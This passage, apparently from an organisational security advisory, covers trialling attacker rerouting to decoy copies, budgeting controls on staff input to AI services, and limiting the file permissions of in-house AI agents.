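7. **Try rerouting attackers to a copy on a few applications.** The results are impressive, but nobody has yet shown that the method copes with real customers or changing addresses.

Controls on what employees type into AI services protect against leaks, so they belong in a separate budget. An organisation that handles medical or legal files may rank them near the top. The permissions of an organisation's own AI agents belong with the second item, because an agent that can read every file is as valuable to a thief as a key with the same access.
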